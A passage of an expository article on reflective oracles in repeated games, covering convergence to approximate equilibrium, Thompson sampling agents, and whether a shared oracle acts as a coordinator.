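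Kalai and Lehrer's condition then holds. The 2016 paper had suggested this without proving it. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any infinitely repeated game with computable payoffs, Bayesian players with such priors eventually play $\varepsilon$-like an approximate equilibrium, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up choosing heads with probability close to 1/2.

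Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the set violates one of his requirements. The set contains a strategy that, in round $t$, queries the oracle about the $t$-th program on the list and does the opposite of what the oracle predicts that program will do. Every deterministic strategy in the set appears somewhere on the list, and this strategy is certain to choose differently from it in the corresponding round. The set therefore contains a randomising strategy but none of the pure strategies it might produce.

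Foster and Young's argument does not apply here for another reason. The oracle determines what the unfinished programs count as doing, which affects the players' forecasts, so it can make two choices exactly equal in value. But it can do this only for payoffs that a program can compute. There are only countably many of these, so a payoff drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of being one of them. The two theorems do not conflict, because they concern different payoffs.

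The paper also considers artificial agents that don't know the rules of the game or even that there are other players. Bayesian best responses can fail here, because an agent may wrongly believe that an action is too dangerous to try and so never discover its mistake. The paper instead uses Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that each agent is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response then approaches 1. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike warns that this need not lead to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since always defecting is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on the agents' priors and on chance.

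### Whether the oracle is a coordinator

In a game played only once, the oracle serves as a coordinator. Each player asks it a question and does what the answer implies. In the coordination game, one reflective oracle makes both players choose 1, another makes both choose 2, and a third makes both randomize. If Row uses the first oracle and Column uses the second, they get nothing, even though both oracles satisfy the definition.

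In a repeated game the oracle has less influence over which equilibrium the players approach, because their priors, their patience and the history of play also matter, and they learn about each other by observation. But the oracle still fixes in advance how to break ties and how to treat programs that never finish, which allows each player's prior to include the other's best response. Nachbar had concluded that for players who both optimise and predict, much of what leads them to equilibrium must be settled before the game begins, and a shared oracle settles part of it.

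Giving each player a separate oracle would not avoid the problem. Wyeth and colleagues note that the oracles would have to answer questions about one another consistently, and that consistent answers are again a fixed point that somebody has to select. They write that an oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point", and they find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same one. They suggest, more speculatively, that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

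Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell when they have settled. Players could therefore approximate an oracle without an outside device if their programs all settled on the same oracle. Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure also works only if all the players have adopted it.
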